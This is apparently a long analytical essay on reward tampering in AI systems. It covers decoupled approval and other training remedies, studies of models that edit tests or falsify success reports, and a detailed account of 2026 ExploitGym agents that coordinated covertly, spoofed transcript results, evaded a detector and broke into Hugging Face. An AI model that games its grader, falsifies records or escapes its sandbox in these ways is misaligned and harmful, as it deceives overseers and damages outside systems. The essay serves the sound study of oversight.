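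An agent can gain from influencing something only if that thing lies on a path from the agent's action to its reward. The reward function's settings lie on such a path, so the agent may gain by tampering with them. The diagram can't establish that it would, because the installed reward function might already give the maximum reward everywhere. If a designer removes the path, the agent no longer has a reason to tamper with the settings.

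### Judging plans by the present settings

One way to remove the route is to make the agent judge its plans by the settings in force when it makes them. If *S* is the state of the grid and *θ* stands for the two settings, an ordinary agent planning at time *k* adds up R(S, θ) over the future using whatever settings will apply at each later step. The redesigned agent adds up

R(S at each later step, θ at time k)

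A plan to flip a setting tomorrow no longer raises this total.

The agent may still care about its future settings because they will affect its later actions. If it now values rocks and foresees that meeting the user will make it collect diamonds instead, it will avoid the user and keep collecting rocks. It thus resists a correction without rewriting its reward function. Everitt and colleagues therefore also consider an agent that plans as if its current settings would govern all its later actions, even though they won't. This agent neither avoids the user nor seeks out the squares that flip the settings, and in the example it ends up collecting diamonds.

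The argument assumes that the settings affect the world only through the agent's own actions. It would fail if, for example, other people could read the settings and used them to decide whether to cooperate with the agent. The argument also does not rule out the agent feeding false information to its reward function. To prevent this, the paper suggests basing the reward on what the agent believes about the world. An agent that tapes a picture of a diamond over its camera knows there is no diamond, so it gains nothing, provided the reward function can interpret the agent's beliefs correctly.

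An agent of this kind calculates the reward of each future it predicts. Developers don't usually give a language model a reward function to plan with, so they have to remove its reason to tamper by changing which actions training reinforces.

### Decoupled approval

In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) found a way to avoid giving an agent an incentive to tamper. Their agent learns from *approval*, a supervisor's judgement of how good an action would be, including its later consequences. Because the judgement already covers those consequences, training uses only the approval at each step and ignores later feedback.

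In ordinary approval training, the agent carries out an action and receives feedback on it. If the action corrupts the feedback, it raises its own score. In *decoupled approval*, the agent draws two actions independently from its *policy*, the probabilities with which it chooses each action. It carries out one, *a*, and asks the supervisor about the other, *k*. Training then uses the supervisor's feedback to make *k* more or less likely and leaves *a* out of the calculation.

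Let δ(k) be the supervisor's honest opinion of *k*, and let c(a) be the amount that carrying out *a* adds to any feedback. The change to the model's weights is proportional to

[δ(k) + c(a)] × ∇ log π(k)

Here π(k) is the probability of drawing *k*, and ∇ log π(k), which statisticians call the *score function*, is the direction in which to move the weights to make *k* more likely. Because *a* and *k* are independent, the average change splits into two parts:

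E[δ(k) × ∇ log π(k)] + E[c(a)] × E[∇ log π(k)]

The last factor is zero. To average ∇ log π(k), multiply each action's value by its probability and add them up:

Σ π(k) × ∇π(k)/π(k) = ∇ Σ π(k) = ∇1 = 0

The probabilities sum to 1 whatever the weights, so the gradient of their sum is zero. The average update is therefore the same with corrupted feedback as with honest feedback.

In a simple example, working deserves an approval of 1 and tampering deserves 0, tampering adds 10 to any feedback, and the agent currently does each half the time. In ordinary approval training, working scores 1 and tampering scores 10. In decoupled training, the agent tampers half the time whichever action it asks about, so working averages 1 + 5 = 6 and tampering averages 0 + 5 = 5. Working leads by 1, the same as the difference in the approval the two actions deserve.

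### Where the derivation fails

The method requires corruption to add the same amount to the feedback whatever the question, an assumption Uesato and colleagues consider too strong for many real settings. An agent might alter the supervisor's instructions so that only that alteration earns praise. In the example, feedback on tampering would average 5 and feedback on working only 1, so training would strengthen tampering. If the agent tampered just 5% of the time, feedback on tampering would average 0.5, and training would still favor working. The researchers suspect that the method can tolerate such actions if they are rare enough at each step, but they have not proved it.

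Editing a test file so that everything passes breaks the assumption in a milder way. If honest tests give good work a score of 1 and bad work a score of 0, and the agent edits the file half the time, good work still averages 1 and bad work averages 0.5. The gap narrows as the edits become more common and disappears when the agent makes them every time, at which point the feedback contains no information about the quality of the work.

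The agent draws *a* and *k* independently at each step, but its policy changes during training, so it tends to tamper and to ask about tampering during the same periods. This correlation did no harm in the method derived above. In a second version, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value, it made tampering look good until the researchers added a correction. They ran each method 100 times on a problem with two actions. The corrected version favoured the right action more than 80% of the time in 98 runs, the uncorrected version in 15, and ordinary approval in none.

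The method also depends on a supervisor whose approval is accurate, and who must judge actions that nobody carried out.

### Rewards stored in blocks

To test these ideas, Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built *REALab*, a simulated three-dimensional world with no protected channel for the reward. The distance between two blocks on the floor represents the reward's value, and the agent can push or throw the blocks. In the main experiment by Uesato and colleagues, agents collected small apples worth 1 and could unlock a door to reach a large one worth 10. An episode counted as tampering if the feedback the agent read ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

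| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average score from apples |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Ordinary approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, with protected rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The agent with protected rewards had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate is roughly how often an agent disturbs them by accident. Decoupled approval matched that rate. But ordinary approval also produced most of the drop from 78%, even though it does not separate the action taken from the action evaluated. Agents trained with ordinary approval tampered only if the blocks were on their route to the apples, because training gave them no reason to seek the blocks out.

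The approval came from a program that the researchers had trained on the uncorrupted rewards, so the approval agents had an almost ideal supervisor that the standard agent lacked. The drop from 18% to 6% is therefore the fairer measure of decoupling's effect. In the version that estimates action values, the drop was from 26% to 12%. Each figure averages only two training runs, though the two runs gave similar results except under standard training.

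The tampering detector behind the penalty had earlier flagged every episode in which a separate agent tampered. When the researchers used it in training, however, the penalized agent learned to move each block a little at a time, turning back and forth between them, and tampered without setting off the detector in 46% of episodes.

*MONA* (2025) develops the idea of having an overseer reward each step for how useful it looks, while giving the agent no credit for rewards that arrive later. The agent then gains nothing by preparing a trick in its first step that would raise its reward in the tenth. It can still cheat within a single step, which *MONA* treats as an easier problem.

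### Taking away the ability or the reason

In the first section's model, removing access to a record raises *c*, the cost of altering it. Decoupled approval removes the benefit of altering the record without changing *c*. Everitt and colleagues favour removing the benefit because they expect a sufficiently capable agent to find a way around most defences.

Removing access has practical advantages, though. An engineer can check whether a model has permission to write to a test file much more easily than whether every possible corruption would add a constant. Removing access also doesn't require a supervisor who can foresee the consequences of an action.

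*Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026) used 20 training runs of a small coding model to compare two responses to cheating. The first penalised answers that a monitor flagged, which either taught the model to write deceptive explanations or punished valid solutions flagged by mistake. The second had a larger model repair faulty tests during training, which avoided both problems and preserved the model's coding ability. The tasks involved a single round of editing in Python. The paper recommends additional barriers for agents that use databases or keep working in the same container, because they have more to tamper with.

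When a program grades an AI system's code, it makes sense to start by removing the system's access to the grader. Developers can't do that when the grader is a user who talks to the system every day. An assistant that learns from its users' ratings might encourage tastes that are easy to satisfy, and permission settings can't prevent this. Decoupled approval was designed with such cases in mind, but it assumes that any corruption of the feedback shifts the ratings of all actions equally. An assistant that persuades a user to admire its own methods would violate that assumption, because the user would rate those methods more favorably than others.

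### Language models that could reach their scores

Carson Denison and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) ran an early experiment on whether language models would tamper without being specifically trained to. They trained a model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious dishonesty, from flattering users to altering a checklist so that a task looked complete. They then gave it access to a copy of the code that calculated its reward. It rewrote its reward in only 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of those it also edited the tests to hide the change. A model without the earlier training never rewrote its reward in 100,000 trials. These models are now several generations old.

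In more recent experiments, ordinary training has been enough to produce reward tampering. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a 2026 study in which models submitted code in a file that also contained a field for the score. During training, models consistently learned to alter the score instead of solving the task. In another test, they reported whether their own answers were correct, subject to occasional audits. When audits were rare, they learned to claim success every time. If an unaudited false claim earns 1, a caught one loses 1 and an honest admission of failure earns 0, lying earns more on average than honesty whenever audits cover less than half the answers. Raising the penalty to 9 would lower that threshold to 10%.

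A model may also learn to cheat before reinforcement learning begins. Developers often train a model first on examples written by another model. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles and access to the program that tested their answers. When as few as 1% of these training examples contained cheating, the models learned to cheat, and reinforcement learning then made them cheat more often, including on other kinds of task.

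Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) studied how far such habits spread. They taught a model about several cheats, then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's production training where those cheats worked. One cheat made the program exit with a success code before the tests could run. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also misbehaved in ways that training had never rewarded. When asked to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it sabotaged the work in 12% of attempts. After safety training based on conversations, the model behaved well in conversations but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent.

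Preventing the cheating prevented the wider misconduct. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable on these tasks also reduced the misconduct by 75% to 90%, although the model still cheated almost every time. The result suggests that much of the harm came from the model connecting permitted tricks with forbidden conduct in general. But training on harmless tricks can also lead to wider misconduct. *Harmless reward hacks can generalize to misalignment in LLMs* reports that a model trained on such tricks later attempted to cheat in 94% of chess games and tended to choose lenient graders when it could.

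In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), OpenAI repeated some of MacDiarmid's tests on a version of its o3 model from before safety training and found no misaligned behaviour. The results are compatible because OpenAI's model had rarely succeeded at reward hacking during training and so had little cheating to generalise from. The model had, however, come to reason more about how its work would be graded.

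### Following the grader instead of the user

Two models may write equally good code, one to help the user and the other to please the grader. As long as the grader rewards what the user wants, nobody can tell the models apart by their work. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished the two motives by changing what models believed about their graders.

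The researchers generated thousands of fictional articles, memos and papers. In one set, graders reward *list comprehensions*, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. The other set reverses the two preferences. They trained one copy of a model on each set and measured

grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them) − (rate when the grader wants loops)

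A model that wrote comprehensions 90% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second would have a gap of 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. Telling a model only about the grader's preference would not have been enough, because the model might have assumed that users wanted the same thing.

The team applied this method to versions of o3 saved during training, again before safety training. Across 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly followed the grader over users and over OpenAI's leadership as training went on. In a separate honesty test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then found that it could not finish the task without it. The fictional documents set the grader against OpenAI's leadership, with one wanting the task completed and the other wanting honesty. The table gives the share of about 300 runs in which the model broke its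 promise:

| Version of o3 | Grader believed to reward completion | Grader believed to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version usually kept its promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, even though the documents said the leadership wanted the task done. An evaluator who saw only those runs would have thought it reliable. The difference between the columns matters more than the values in them, because the documents probably made all the versions think more about honesty. None of these versions was the o3 that OpenAI released.

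Training in reward hacking widened the gap. Redwood Research had trained a version of the open model gpt-oss-120b to cheat, and that version's gap on comprehensions was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, adds that another model, which had learned the cheating less thoroughly, changed far less.

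Locking such a model out of its grader would protect the score, but the model would still pursue whatever the grader rewards. If that differs from what users want, the model will pursue the wrong goal, and the record will accurately show a high score.

### What an honest record leaves out

Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom (1991) explained why rewarding an agent according to an accurate record can still misdirect its effort. Suppose a salaried teacher divides the day between preparing pupils for tests and encouraging their curiosity. The two tasks are equally tiring, and the teacher is willing to do a certain amount of work without a bonus. If the school pays a bonus for test scores, the teacher gains most by spending all of that time on tests and none on curiosity. If the school considers curiosity essential, the best bonus is therefore zero, even though the test scores are perfectly accurate.

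Wang and Huang apply this reasoning to AI. They prove that an agent will put too little effort into any quality its evaluation leaves out, as in the first section's example of correct and readable code. The proof is sound, but its assumptions don't always hold.

The theorem treats each quality as the product of separate effort. In practice, an hour spent understanding a bug may make the code both more correct and easier to read, so rewarding correctness could improve readability too. The theorem also compares the agent with an ideal one that has the same total effort to spend, so training can make a model better at everything and still leave it short of that ideal.

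The problem also depends on the evaluation leaving out the same qualities every time. A grader could instead score correctness on a random half of the tasks and readability on the rest, without the model knowing which. Both would then carry equal weight on average, so the model in the first section's example would divide its effort evenly and lose nothing. Gujarat's back-checks used a similar principle. This approach works only for qualities that someone can measure at least occasionally.

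Wang and Huang also propose an index for predicting which qualities a model will neglect, which divides the weight the model gives a quality by the weight the principal gives it. They say that a scored quality with an index below 1 will get too little effort, but this is not always true. In the earlier example, if the score counts correctness at half its real value, correctness has an index of 0.75. Readability has a lower index, 0.5, so the model still puts 69% of its effort into correctness, where 50% would be best. A developer who used the index this way would protect correctness even though it already gets too much effort.

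They also argue that the problem grows with the number of tools an agent can use, because the evaluation has to cover how each pair of tools works together. Ten tools and their 45 pairs require 55 checks, while a hundred tools and their 4,950 pairs require 5,050. If a developer can run only five checks per tool, coverage falls from 91% with ten tools to about 10% with a hundred. This prediction is reasonable if most pairs matter, though a single test of the final result may check many pairs at once.

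Wang and Huang then conclude that lower coverage means greater distortion, which doesn't follow from their theorem. Extending the earlier example to many equally valuable qualities gives a loss of about 5% when the grader scores half of them and 0.5% when it scores one in a hundred. In the second case, the weight the model gives to what the principal wants still determines nearly all its work. But if the score's total weight stays the same and falls entirely on that one quality in a hundred, the loss rises to about 71%. The danger therefore depends on how strongly training rewards the few qualities it measures, as well as on how many it leaves out.

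Holmström and Milgrom's remedies include weaker incentives and a different division of work. An employer can give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with a strong bonus, and the rest to a second worker on a salary. The bonus then can't draw effort away from the unmeasured tasks, but the employer still has no good record of how well the second worker does them.

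## OpenAI, July 2026: agents that tried to falsify their transcripts

Language models were cheating on ordinary tests well before the summer of 2026. In June 2025, METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in about 30% of its runs on a set of AI research tasks, and in fewer than 1% of its runs on a larger, more varied set. In May 2026, METR reported that agents often broke constraints and acted deceptively on hard tasks.

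The evidence on whether models are cheating less is mixed. Barber and Denain reported that they were. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a model that increasingly searched for hidden files and evaluation code during one training run. Both could be right, since developers patch the cheats they know about while training continues to reward the rest. Rates also vary with the set-up. In one cybersecurity test, OpenAI found that the rate at which a model broke into surrounding systems could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software.

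The most serious known case began in that test, ExploitGym. In July 2026, agents taking it tried to falsify the record of their work, and hundreds of them broke into another company's computers to find out how OpenAI would score them.

### Impossible tasks and a shared message board

ExploitGym gives an agent a program with a known weakness. The agent must use it to obtain a hidden piece of data, called a *flag*, which proves that it got in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on these tasks and intended each to work alone, without internet access. Most of the agents that later caused trouble ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

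Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake, because the specified weakness did not let anyone reach the flag. The benchmark's creators estimated the share at 30% to 40%. OpenAI's models had never produced a correct answer to 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Since this is below the creators' estimate, either the estimate is too high, or models had obtained some flags by a forbidden route and OpenAI had counted them as correct.

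Agents with impossible tasks looked for other ways to pass. All the agents could install software from a shared internal service called Artifactory, and some discovered they could use it to leave notes for one another. On 8 July, one of them asked for help there with a task it had concluded was impossible. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had joined this message board by 13 July and had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Two of the investigators work for METR and the third for Redwood Research.

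Ninety-three percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had solved. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. This is good evidence that the broken tasks caused the cheating, though agents would also have asked for help more often with tasks that were merely hard.

### A check that OpenAI was not running

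Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how the benchmark generated its flags, so they could produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything, and OpenAI's grader would have accepted it. But their instructions allowed them to get a flag only by exploiting the specified weakness, and some agents had read the benchmark's published paper, which describes a second check on how the agent obtained the flag. They expected a model to read their transcripts and fail them.

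OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents spent days trying to deceive a reader of transcripts that did not exist.

They called an agent "poisoned" once the flag had appeared in its transcript by the wrong route, because they thought the reader would find it there. Hundreds of agents divided up the work of getting around this. Some tried to replace the target program with an easier one, some to falsify transcripts, and some to tamper with the grader. Several took risks that could help only other agents. For example, an agent near the end of its budget might leave a program running to report how the grader worked after the agent itself had stopped. One such program revealed the beginning of the command that started the grader, but the investigators saw no general method of defeating the grader by 13 July.

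In Tirole's model of collusion, the agent has to pay the supervisor to stay silent. These AI agents mostly helped one another without payment. OpenAI attributes this partly to training that had rewarded models for working together when they were given a tool for doing so. Keeping agents apart is a control, like keeping traders and clerks apart, but it is weaker if the agents will cooperate without a bribe as soon as they can communicate.

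About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes them as looking for solutions to their tasks, but Wijk and colleagues conclude that they were mainly trying to understand the grader. Of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 showed interest in information about the grader or access to it, and for about 60 this seemed to be the main motive. An AI model made these classifications, and the investigators did not check them closely. Wijk and colleagues' explanation is still more plausible than OpenAI's, because the agents could already produce the flags.

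The prospect of a transcript check may have prevented some false passes, since an agent that expected no check could simply have submitted the flag. The investigators did not establish how many agents submitted the flag anyway.

### Logs inside the container and the record outside it

Each agent worked in a *container*, a closed-off part of a computer with its own files. These files included some logs of the agent's actions, which agents often edited or deleted. This did not change the transcript that OpenAI's systems stored elsewhere. Agents usually understood that the logs and the transcript were separate, and one concluded that the log it could reach was "Not source of truth". Some agents still deleted log entries in case it helped.

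The investigators found no case in which an agent rewrote an earlier entry in the outside transcript, but some agents added false new ones. When an agent runs a command, software on the agent's side carries it out and sends back the result, which goes into the transcript. Some agents gained control of that software and could make the transcript show one command with an invented result while a different command ran.

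In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript shows "SPOOFTEST". The investigators found falsified results in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts, or roughly 7%. All were small, obvious tests of this kind. An agent had to set up the deception first, and the transcript recorded those steps.

| Record | What agents did to it by 13 July |
|---|---|
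| Logs inside the agent's container | Edited and deleted them, without changing the outside transcript |
| Earlier entries in the outside transcript | Tried to remove them, with no known success |
| New results entering the outside transcript | Falsified some in about 7% of the transcripts studied |
| Messages on the shared board | Tried to edit and delete some, with no known success |

Storing the transcript outside the container thus protected existing entries but could not ensure that new ones were true. Barings' London office had a similar problem when it received profit figures that Leeson's staff had produced by rewriting prices. To catch a false result, OpenAI would have needed a second account of what the command did, from a source the agent did not control.

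The outside transcript also depended on the container because containers sometimes crashed and returned to an earlier state, which erased the agent's most recent activity from the transcript. Some poisoned agents tried to cause such a reset to erase the flag. The investigators saw no sign that any succeeded, but resets that happened anyway removed an estimated 3% to 4% of what these agents did after finding the board.

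At least 20% of the agents studied expressed a clear interest in altering their transcripts. An earlier estimate of about 50% used looser criteria that also counted some other kinds of tampering with the grader. Nearly all the transcripts came from agents that had used the message board, so neither these percentages nor the 7% applies to the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI launched. The 7% is probably too low even for the agents studied, because the model that searched for falsified results missed some.

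OpenAI acknowledges that models tried to erase or alter their outputs and logs, but says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with 96 transcripts containing false results, unless OpenAI's graders and monitors use a different record or the statement covers different runs. OpenAI does not explain the discrepancy. The investigators' finding deserves more weight because they describe particular cases and explain how they counted them.

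Agents made much less effort to hide their reasoning. A search for agents planning to manipulate their chain of thought to fool the grader found none, and many openly described their deceptions there. The investigators suggest this may be because OpenAI tries not to train on the chain of thought, so models have not learned that a grader might read it. Agents also rarely wrote about deceiving people. Between three and six considered alerting a human to what was happening, but none did.

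### Warnings that did not stop the tests

The message board of 8 July was not the first. Agents in training had begun leaving one another notes in Artifactory in May, and OpenAI had several chances to notice:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using a message board and cases of forbidden internet access | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know the board existed |
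| 27 June | A security alert led responders to ExploitGym agents using Artifactory to exchange messages | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator access to Artifactory | OpenAI rebuilt the service, fixed the flaw and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 17 July | OpenAI learned that someone had broken into Hugging Face | It asked, as a customer, whether the intruder had reached its data |
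| 19 July | An alert showed unusual use of Artifactory credentials | It began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later |

OpenAI had given many separate workloads the same credential for Artifactory. Agents used it to create the first message board without exploiting any flaw, and on 26 June they combined it with a flaw to become administrators. Separate credentials would have made it easier to trace each action to an agent. They might not have prevented the notes, because an agent could leave one with only the permissions for installing software. OpenAI removed the shared credential from new workloads before it resumed testing, but agents built another board within about a day.

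Responders handled the repair of 5 and 6 July much as Société Générale's staff handled their queries about Kerviel, which they closed once a discrepancy had gone away. They restored the service and blocked the route to administrator access. The rebuild erased the message board only as a side effect. The leaders in charge had not realized that agents were cooperating, so they did not ask whether the agents would cooperate again.

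Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, criticises the technical report for quoting essentially none of the models' or OpenAI employees' reasoning. This matters most for 27 June, when responders already knew about the message board. OpenAI does not explain the advice to let the test continue, so readers cannot tell whether the staff lacked information, authority or concern.

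The delay also affected the model. OpenAI was training the research model while agents had the earlier message board and forbidden internet access, and training rewarded some of the cheating. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a high reward. Agents became much more likely to share data without permission over one of the training runs that contributed to the model. By the time OpenAI wiped the board, training had reinforced the habits that led agents to build a new one.

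Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies AI agents, told Insurance Journal that cheating outside cybersecurity tests was the more concerning sign (*OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked by Its Own Rogue AI*, 2026). A model that breaks into systems during a hacking test might have misread the test's limits. That explanation doesn't apply to the software library case, or to the many ExploitGym agents that wrote that they knew the attack on Hugging Face was out of scope.

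### The events of 19 July

On 13 July, agents stole the key that Artifactory used to sign administrators' credentials. Six days later, agents went further into OpenAI's own systems in two incidents. In one, they escaped from a container and took control of the machine it ran on. In the other, agents running on a different unreleased model found the key and some tools that earlier agents had left in shared storage. These files were enough for them to regain administrator access without communicating with the earlier agents.

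According to OpenAI, agents that day read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. These included credentials belonging to the company's security monitoring tool, which had raised the alert earlier that day. OpenAI does not report that the agents used those credentials to interfere with the tool. An agent also took over the connections to the container it was supposed to be attacking, which OpenAI's timeline describes as taking control of active evaluation infrastructure.

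### OpenAI's remedies

OpenAI stopped using the research model and locked away its weights. It removed Artifactory from the research sandboxes and began requiring stronger sandboxes, with two separate layers of network controls that the code inside should not be able to change. It also paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and in late August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

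Before the incident, OpenAI monitored the chain of thought in many of its main training runs and in most of its staff's use of coding agents, but not in these evaluations. It now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If the staff cannot confirm within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the work. On 27 June, the test continued because nobody decided it had to stop. OpenAI is also clarifying who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it.

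OpenAI calculates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. This estimate is probably somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI had already made those monitors better at detecting the kinds of behaviour seen in this incident. A fairer test would use misconduct of a kind the monitors' developers had not seen. Still, these agents discussed their plans so openly that even a fairly crude monitor might have caught them.

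Other changes address the reasons for cheating. OpenAI is expanding its use of graders that reward a model for reporting a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. In ExploitGym, an agent with an impossible task could pass only by cheating. OpenAI is also training models to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them. During the attack, one agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" on the board.

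In its August accounts, OpenAI proposes no specific way to verify the tool results that enter a transcript. Stronger sandboxes should make those results harder to falsify. Tamper-evident logs, which a later section covers, would expose a rewritten entry but not one that was false when first recorded.

### What the investigators could not see

The investigators agreed with OpenAI to examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July. They found that nobody had rewritten earlier transcript entries in that period, but the agents gained their widest access later. The investigators could not rule out that agents succeeded after that period, up to 19 July. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had twice obtained administrator access to the service that held it, so agents could in principle have altered that evidence too. The investigators thought this unlikely because they saw no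 successful deletions and little reason for agents to attempt them.

On their first two visits, the investigators worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. OpenAI later estimated that these covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, it then supplied almost 1,200 transcripts chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators already had some of these. They did not learn until this visit that agents had falsified tool results.

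To find out how much was still missing, they picked 100 messages from the board at random and looked for the action that had produced each one. They found the exact action for 93, a likely author for six more, and nothing for the last. This reconciliation of two records is good evidence that few agents were missing from the set. It is weaker than comparing a ledger with a warehouse's own list, because OpenAI supplied both records.

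A skilful enough falsification might leave no trace in a transcript. The investigators argue that if agents had managed this, they would have expected to also find cases between the crude tests they saw and a perfect deception, and they found none. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that their search would have caught the intermediate cases.

The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to search the transcripts, because many ran to millions of tokens and nobody could read them all in six days. The model missed the falsified results of the agent that had started the message board. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents it was reading about. For example, when an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocent description, the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators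 did not catch the model lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed if it had lied.

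## Claude Opus 4.6: a model that helped repair its own tests

A few months before Wijk and colleagues relied on a suspect model to search the evidence, Anthropic made a similar choice, also under time pressure. Before Claude Opus 4.6 was released in February 2026, Anthropic's staff used the model extensively to debug the software that was testing it, analyse the results and fix problems. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, the company's account of its pre-release tests, discloses this in a single paragraph.

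### What a repair can change

The disclosure does not describe the individual repairs, but a hypothetical case shows why they matter. Suppose a model passes 60 of 100 tasks. Some of the 40 failures were caused by crashes in the test software, and an engineer asks the model to find and exclude those runs. If ten runs really crashed, the correct score is 60 out of 90, or 67%. If the model also excludes ten of its genuine failures, the score rises to 60 out of 80, or 75%. All the exclusions look like routine maintenance, so the engineer would have to read the runs to tell which were justified. As with a manager's estimate of bad debts, the result depends on a judgement made by the party it affects.

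In a test of dangerous abilities, such as helping to build a weapon, a low score is reassuring, so a model trying to seem safe would exclude its successes.

Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model, meaning one with aims its developers did not intend, could "influence the very infrastructure designed to measure its capabilities". It considered the risk small in this case because it thought models trained by its current methods were unlikely to have dangerous aims that they pursue consistently, and it had found no evidence of such aims in Opus 4.6. It also said that teams working to short deadlines may accept code changes they don't fully understand, and that it was developing mitigations.

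Peter Wildeford, a forecaster quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*, objected to this use of the model and to how much of the evaluation Claude models had carried out. Anthropic's second reason, that it found no evidence of dangerous aims, is partly circular because the company relied on tests, and the model had helped repair the software for some of its tests. The first reason doesn't have this problem because it rests on experience with earlier models.

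A clean test result is weaker evidence of safety if the model helped repair the tests and could have spoiled them. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a new model has dangerous aims, and that sound tests would detect such aims 90% of the time. If the tests find nothing, the chance falls to about 0.2%. Now suppose that a model with dangerous aims would manage to spoil the tests half the time while repairing them. It would escape detection in 55% of cases instead of 10%, and a clean result would lower the chance of dangerous aims only to about 1.1%.

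### Anthropic's fuller defence

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, which followed on 10 February, addresses that question. One of its main claims is that Opus 4.6 is very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from the company's assessment.

Part of the argument is that the model made too many mistakes to keep a secret. It got dates wrong and deleted files by accident, so it would probably have given itself away somewhere in so many tests. In a test called SHADE-Arena, Anthropic told it to complete a hidden side task without alerting a monitor, and it succeeded only 18% of the time when the monitor could read its reasoning. Another test looked at whether it could misbehave rarely enough to go unnoticed, but this went so badly that Anthropic put no confidence in the result.

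Anthropic had also practised auditing models it had deliberately made misbehave. An automated auditor working alone found the planted behaviour in seven of ten models. One of the three it missed was quietly doing poor research, which is easy to mistake for ordinary incompetence. In a later exercise, a person working with an auditing agent identified all three sabotaging models and flagged neither of the two harmless ones. All of these models were weaker than Opus 4.6.

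Claude models also scored and monitored Opus 4.6, so Anthropic considered whether those models might have covered for it. Researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts from the most important settings. They picked a substantial minority of these at random or by other methods that did not depend on a model's scores. They found few important misses by the evaluators and no sign of deliberate tampering with scores. In an appendix on trust in automated tools, Anthropic explains that the evaluators were Opus 4.5 and earlier models, which it trusts mainly because people had checked their output.

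This human reading is the best part of the defence because it does not rely on one Claude model's judgement of another. But it can only rule out tampering that is fairly common. If people read 300 random transcripts and find no tampering, the true rate could still be as high as 1%. For SHADE-Arena, the researchers read only a handful of transcripts.

None of Anthropic's arguments for this claim deals directly with repairs to the test code, though its general rules for code offer some protection. People review changes before they enter the company's shared code, and a Claude model reads many of them too, but these reviews cover only some research code. An employee usually has to approve an unfamiliar command before Anthropic's coding agent can run it. Anthropic concedes that this check appears weak against even simple attempts to make a command look relevant, because almost every command is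 harmless and people stop reading closely. Most of its staff approve code changes automatically.

### METR's doubts

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) covers a version that Anthropic revised in March. METR agreed that the risk of the model's actions leading to a catastrophe was very low but not negligible. But it recorded its view as "Uncertain" on the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide its goals. It expected the model to recognise many of the test scenarios as artificial, and good behaviour in a scenario the model recognises as artificial proves little.

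METR also said it was more confident in its overall conclusion because the public had already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. Anthropic did not have that evidence when it decided to release the model.

METR's other findings suggest a more ordinary danger. On one set of long software tasks, Opus 4.6 cheated in more than 10% of runs. It also seemed to excuse incomplete work often, for instance by calling a solution "directionally correct". Anthropic reports that the model sometimes falsified the results of tools that had failed, and attributes such lapses largely to eagerness to finish the task. That is probably right, but a model that is only trying to finish could still fake a result or leave the test wrong when left alone to repair it. Anthropic's two reasons for thinking the risk is small both concern hidden, dangerous aims, so neither addresses this danger.

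The human checks were not fully independent either. Opus 4.6 had scored so highly on most automated tests of research ability that the tests could no longer set an upper limit on that ability, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. In their final answers, none thought that better tools could let the model replace a junior researcher within three months. But METR points out that five had first said this was likely or already possible, and changed their answers after Anthropic followed up with them. They may have misunderstood the question, though METR thought the follow-up might have put pressure on them.

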